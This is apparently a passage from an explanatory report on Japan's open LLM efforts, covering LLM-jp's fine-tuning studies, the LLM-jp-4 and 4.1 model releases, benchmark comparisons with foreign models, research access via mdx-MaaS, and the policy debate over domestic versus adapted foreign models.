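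Other entrants give better evidence of wider access. *ヒント・手順・Python コード生成、実行による多段パイプラインを用いた数学回答能力の向上* (Yamasaka and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a system built by a web developer who had taught mathematics in public schools for about ten years and a programmer taking part as an individual. They joined because their home graphics cards and rented cloud machines weren't enough. Their system raised the score on first-year high-school mathematics from 0.067 to 0.667, but did slightly worse than the baseline on second-year junior-high problems.

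Miyao also promised to release more than 1,000 tuned models. They come from *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), a study with Miyao as a corresponding author. The team tuned 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters (four English, four Chinese and four Japanese) on ten datasets under controlled conditions, producing 1,070 models. A laboratory with few GPUs could study these models without training them itself.

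The study's main finding concerns perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Tuning data with low perplexity for the base model tended to bring larger gains, and perplexity was often a better predictor of gains than the data's similarity to the test. All the tuning data was in English, yet it also improved results on a Japanese version of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. This limits Sekine's 2024 argument for tuning with examples by Japanese writers but does not refute it, because a multiple-choice exam does not measure how well a model writes Japanese.

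### Kurohashi's "sovereign" ecosystem

At the same symposium, Kurohashi (2025) made a more political case in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, a talk subtitled "Building a Sovereign LLM Ecosystem through Open and Team Science". Like Rio Yokota in 2024, he objected to a few organisations monopolising LLM research behind closed doors. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had begun to release models, but not their training data. He considered the impact of LLMs on society "far too great to be handled by a small number of private organizations".

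Kurohashi's slides do not define "sovereign", but he evidently did not mean that Japan should work alone, since he named American and Swiss projects among LLM-jp's fully open peers. His argument is about who builds and controls the technology, while Miyao's is about whether it works in languages other than English. The difference matters if a foreign model turns out to serve Japanese users best. Miyao's tools could reveal this and would help the foreign developer improve further, but Kurohashi's objection to concentrated control would remain.

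Both arguments involve training data. Kurohashi repeated his 2023 point that models learn from very little Japanese text, which he said makes up 1.4% of the most widely used collection of web text. That collection has 20 trillion tokens, so its Japanese portion still amounts to about 280 billion, nearly as many as LLM-jp used in total for its first model. To add material that web collections may lack, LLM-jp was negotiating for classical texts from the National Institute of Japanese Literature and 300,000 government publications from the National Diet Library. Together they would supply 14.6 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the 10 trillion planned for the next models. LLM-jp could check whether so small an addition improves a model's knowledge of Japan by training with and without it and comparing the results on a test such as jculture.

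## 2026: LLM-jp-4, the distance to US models and reliance on foreign developers

Miyao was due to speak on "Post-training and Evaluation of LLM-jp Models" on 5 November 2026, at the second Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models. The programme, NII's *LLMC シンポジウム* (2026), gives nine working groups about two hours in total. No abstract, slides or recording of his talk has been found, nor any interview with him from 2026. LLM-jp (2026) lists a report from him at its meeting of 21 April, alongside an overview of the new models by Takashi Kodama. NII's own account of those models is therefore the best guide to what his group worked on that year.

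### LLM-jp-4 and LLM-jp-4.1

In April 2026 LLM-jp released two models that it had trained from random parameters instead of starting from another developer's model. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* describes their designs. The 8B model follows the design of Meta's Llama 2. It has 8.6 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The 32B-A3B model follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and is a mixture of experts with about 32 billion parameters. It uses eight of its 128 "experts" for each token, so only 3.8 billion parameters are in use at a time.

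Both models were trained on ABCI with about 11.7 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters in use by training tokens suggests that the 8B model needed less than a third of the computation used for the 172B model of 2024, and the mixture of experts about an eighth. A 33B model that uses all its parameters followed in August. By March 2027, NII plans to release a mixture of experts with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them in use at a time. If it were also trained on 11.7 trillion tokens, it would need about as much computation as the 172B model did.

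LLM-jp collected 19.5 trillion tokens for pre-training and used about 10.5 trillion of them. The collection has 17.8 trillion tokens of English and about 700 billion of Japanese, or 3.6%. The Japanese share in training may have been higher, because LLM-jp chose how heavily to sample each part. Kurohashi had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT was trained on very little Japanese. His own project's collection is mostly English, but it has more than twice as much Japanese as the popular web collection he described in 2025.

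LLM-jp tries to use text that third parties can also obtain, which limits what it can add to its training data. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese training text for its own model, according to its report to ABCI. A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, so this is about four trillion characters, probably several times the Japanese text in LLM-jp's collection. LLM-jp's release also omits some of its training text because of licensing constraints, according to the 8B model's page.

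Post-training, the stage Miyao's group works on, had two steps. NII's report to ABCI puts the first at 5.4 billion tokens of example answers, which the team generated from about 1.3 million instructions. The second used about 150,000 preference examples, in which one answer to a request is better than another. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for a request x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

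loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability than the worse one. Teams in LLM-jp's first tuning contest had found that training on such pairs helped with safety.

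LLM-jp-4.1 followed on 28 September 2026 in 8B, 32B-A3B and 33B versions. Only the post-training changed, according to NII (2026) in *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* ("Release of the LLM-jp-4.1 series"). Post-training used about 35 billion tokens, roughly three times as many as before, according to Akinai (2026) in *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開* ("Japanese LLM 'LLM-jp-4.1' released"). That count presumably includes repeated passes over the same data.

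NII reports that the new models do better than LLM-jp-4 in mathematics, science and following instructions. They can also call tools, which means that the model writes a request in a fixed format, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. In 2023 Miyao recommended connecting LLMs to search engines and databases. Tool calling makes that easier to build, though the sources don't show that he added it. NII also shortened the models' answers, because LLM-jp-4 tended to add material that nobody had asked for. For the next version, 4.2, NII is working on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and learns from a score.

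LLM-jp released all three 4.1 models under the Apache 2.0 licence and published the tuning data with them. Another university can therefore repeat the post-training, or change one part of it and see the effect, without paying for pre-training.

### Research access through mdx-MaaS

A laboratory that downloads the 33B model may not have the hardware to run it. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone take up about 66 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary desktop graphics card can hold. LLM-jp also distributes compressed versions, which need less memory but may perform less well.

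Researchers can also use LLM-jp-4.1 through mdx-MaaS, a service that the University of Tokyo develops and runs on GPUs belonging to mdx, the academic platform on which LLM-jp trained its first model. The service has a chat page and a programming interface that lets researchers' own software send requests to the model. NII planned to admit users in stages from about mid-October 2026, and Akinai reports that the trial version is free.

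As NII describes it, mdx-MaaS lets researchers query a finished model but not train one. It could still let considerably more researchers take part in the work of Miyao's group, since evaluation consists largely of sending a model many requests and scoring the replies. They could do that with a commercial chatbot, but mdx-MaaS users can also look through most of the model's training text.

The service is also relevant to Miyao's 2024 definition of transparency, which included how users' text is handled. His university runs the service, though no source connects him with it.

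### The distance to US models

NII's headline comparison used MT-Bench in Japanese and English, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marking the answers out of ten:

| Model | Developer | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | LLM-jp | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | LLM-jp | 7.54 | 7.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 7.33 | 7.85 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 7.29 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 7.14 | 7.69 |

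Both LLM-jp models came out ahead in Japanese, which is a good result for models that people can run on modest hardware. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If marks had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about √(4/80 + 4/80) ≈ 0.32, more than the 8B model's lead of 0.25 over GPT-4o. The error would be smaller if both models tended to lose marks on the same questions. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, so LLM-jp-4's tendency to add unrequested material may have raised its score.

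A larger problem is that GPT-4o dates from May 2024. By late 2026 the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and beating GPT-4o does not show how far LLM-jp-4 is from either. LLM-jp made a similar comparison in December 2024, when its 172B model narrowly beat GPT-3.5. Both times the American model was about two years old. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability can still grow if the leading developers are speeding up.

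MT-Bench also tests short conversations, while much of the competition has moved to agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and operating computers. LLM-jp only added tool calling in September 2026, and NII hopes to improve its models' agent abilities, among other things, in version 4.2.

No test has turned up that compares LLM-jp-4 with the leading American models under the same conditions. The closest is a leaderboard from Swallow LLM, the website of a Tokyo project that adapts foreign models to Japanese. The Swallow team launched it in September 2025 with harder tests of mathematics and programming. GPT-5 already scored close to the maximum on its Japanese tasks, so it would be hard to use those tasks to measure how much better GPT-5's successors are. NII later used the leaderboard's software to test LLM-jp-4.1, but compared it with its predecessor, LLM-jp-4.

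LLM-jp's models compare less well with foreign models in human votes than in MT-Bench scores. In *LLM-jp Chatbot Arena*, Kiyomaru, Sugiyama and colleagues ran a platform with ten models for about seven months. Users asked their own questions and voted for the better of two anonymous answers. In Japanese conversation, they preferred gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to LLM-jp-3.1, the series before LLM-jp-4. The votes predate LLM-jp-4, which may have closed that gap.

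Some indirect evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, an American company that combines many tests into one index. Murata (2026), in *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* ("Why 30B-class open models are 'hot' now"), used this index to compare recent models of about the same size as LLM-jp-4 33B. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, Meta's Muse Glimmer 35 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 24. OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b also scored 24. Murata mentions LLM-jp-4 33B as a new Japanese option but gives no score for it.

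On llm-jp-eval, NII had found the April models about level with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. That suggests they would score roughly 24 or below on the index, less than half of Qwen3.8-27B's score. This is a rough guess, since the index is not a test of Japanese and LLM-jp has improved its models since April. If it is roughly right, LLM-jp is well behind the best foreign open models of its own size, and much of the gap can't be due to its models having fewer parameters.

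Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 points, the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters. It also beat the estimated scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Murata describes as a few generations old. The Qwen model fits on a gaming PC when compressed. This helps Japanese users who are willing to use a Chinese model, but it doesn't show that Japan could build a comparable model itself.

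Companies in Japan have a similar problem. Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo developer, released its own model, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, on 27 October 2026. Akinai (2026) reports in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開* ("PFN releases Japanese generative AI 'PLaMo 3.1 Prime'") that PFN acknowledged the model trailed every rival in its comparison in mathematics, coding and answering questions by web search. The model's selling point is that companies can run its research tool on their own machines and keep confidential documents there.

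### The dispute over dependence

*Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (The Japan News, 2025) reports the government's case for a Japanese model, relying on unnamed sources. Officials feared that Japanese data would flow abroad and that foreign models would spread errors about Japan. They did not know what text those models were trained on, and worried that the developers' national viewpoints could shape the answers. When Itsunori Onodera, a senior politician in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), asked China's DeepSeek about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, the response described them as "an inherent territory of China".

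The plan was for Japanese organisations to handle every stage. NICT would supply Japanese text and develop a model with PFN, and Sakura Internet was expected to offer it from data centres in Japan. By March 2026 NICT had built a 208-billion-parameter model from scratch, which it described as faithful to Japanese culture and identity. NICT and PFN had also jointly produced models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters.

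Japan can address some of these worries without a Japanese model. Running a foreign open-weight model on a server in Japan keeps data in the country. Developers can reduce errors about Japan by training a foreign model on better Japanese text. A slant like DeepSeek's is harder to rule out, because nobody outside the company knows everything that went into the model. That is a reason to prefer a fully open model, but a Japanese model with secret training data would reassure only the officials who could inspect it.

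Akihisa Shiozaki, who helped shape the LDP's AI policy, took a more modest view of what Japan needs. In January 2026 he said Japan was not trying to compete head-on with GPT or Claude (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*). He expected local models for particular uses to complement foreign general-purpose ones, within a regulatory framework. His view is compatible with much of the government's plan, since answering questions about Japanese administration is one such use. The two differ if the foreign general-purpose models become unavailable, because his approach relies on them.

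If Japan lost access to a leading American model, LLM-jp-4 would be a poor substitute. It could keep simpler services running, but so could any open-weight model already on a Japanese server, because developers can't recall downloaded copies. The more lasting risk is that foreign developers stop publishing their weights, or that their governments stop them. Japan would then need people who know how to pre-train models, and this is the strongest security reason for doing some pre-training in Japan before the need arises.

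Miyao is not on record about the government's plan or Shiozaki's view.

### Adapting foreign models, and the reply from transparency

Swallow is the main academic example of the cheaper route, adapting foreign open models. Laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo and researchers at the national institute AIST have done this since 2023, beginning with Llama 2, to which they added 16,000 Japanese tokens. Okazaki describes the project's history in *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* ("Building reasoning LLMs through continual pre-training"). In February 2026 the team released adapted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.

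According to AIST's report to ABCI, the team continued gpt-oss's pre-training on a mixture centred on Japanese, together with English, code and mathematics. It then tuned the model on example answers and finished with reinforcement learning. This approach reduces the training needed because OpenAI had already taught the model grammar, facts and programming, whereas LLM-jp had to teach its own model all of that with 11.7 trillion tokens. On JamC-QA, extra Japanese training greatly improved a Llama model's knowledge of Japan, which suggests that this approach can also provide much of the cultural fit that supporters of a national model want.

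LLM-jp has some evidence to the contrary. Its image-and-text model, LLM-jp-4-VL 9B beta, which is built on LLM-jp-4 8B, matched Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on average in Japanese tasks after about a tenth as much image-and-text training. It did especially well on Japanese culture and common sense. That result could reflect the Japanese base model or the Japanese images and text used in later training. Giving a Qwen base the same later training would separate the two effects.

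The reply from transparency is that researchers can better trace LLM-jp-4's errors to its training text. Swallow's team can publish everything it adds to gpt-oss or Qwen3, but not the text those models were originally trained on, because OpenAI and Alibaba have not released it. If an adapted model gives a wrong answer about Japanese law, researchers can search the added text for the cause but have to guess about the rest. With LLM-jp-4, they can search most of the training text. In the abstract of a lecture on 2 September 2026, Kurohashi made transparency and reliability central and presented LLM-jp as a way to build an open foundation for generative AI in Japan.

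This answer is stronger for science than for most users. A company choosing a model for customer service will probably care more about how well it works than about whether a university can trace its mistakes. Transparency alone also doesn't require a Japanese model. Switzerland's Apertus is fully open too, and NII invited one of the project's leaders to speak at the November symposium. A Japanese project also gives Japan control over which Japanese text the model is trained on, and experience of training at scale.

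The two routes share people and tools. Naoaki Okazaki works on Swallow and leads LLM-jp's group for images and text. The Swallow team presented its reasoning models at an LLM-jp meeting in February 2026, where Miyao also gave a report, according to LLM-jp. An adapted model is also a useful control for a model trained from scratch. If both receive the same Japanese text and tuning, the difference in their scores gives an estimate of the effect of the foreign pre-training.
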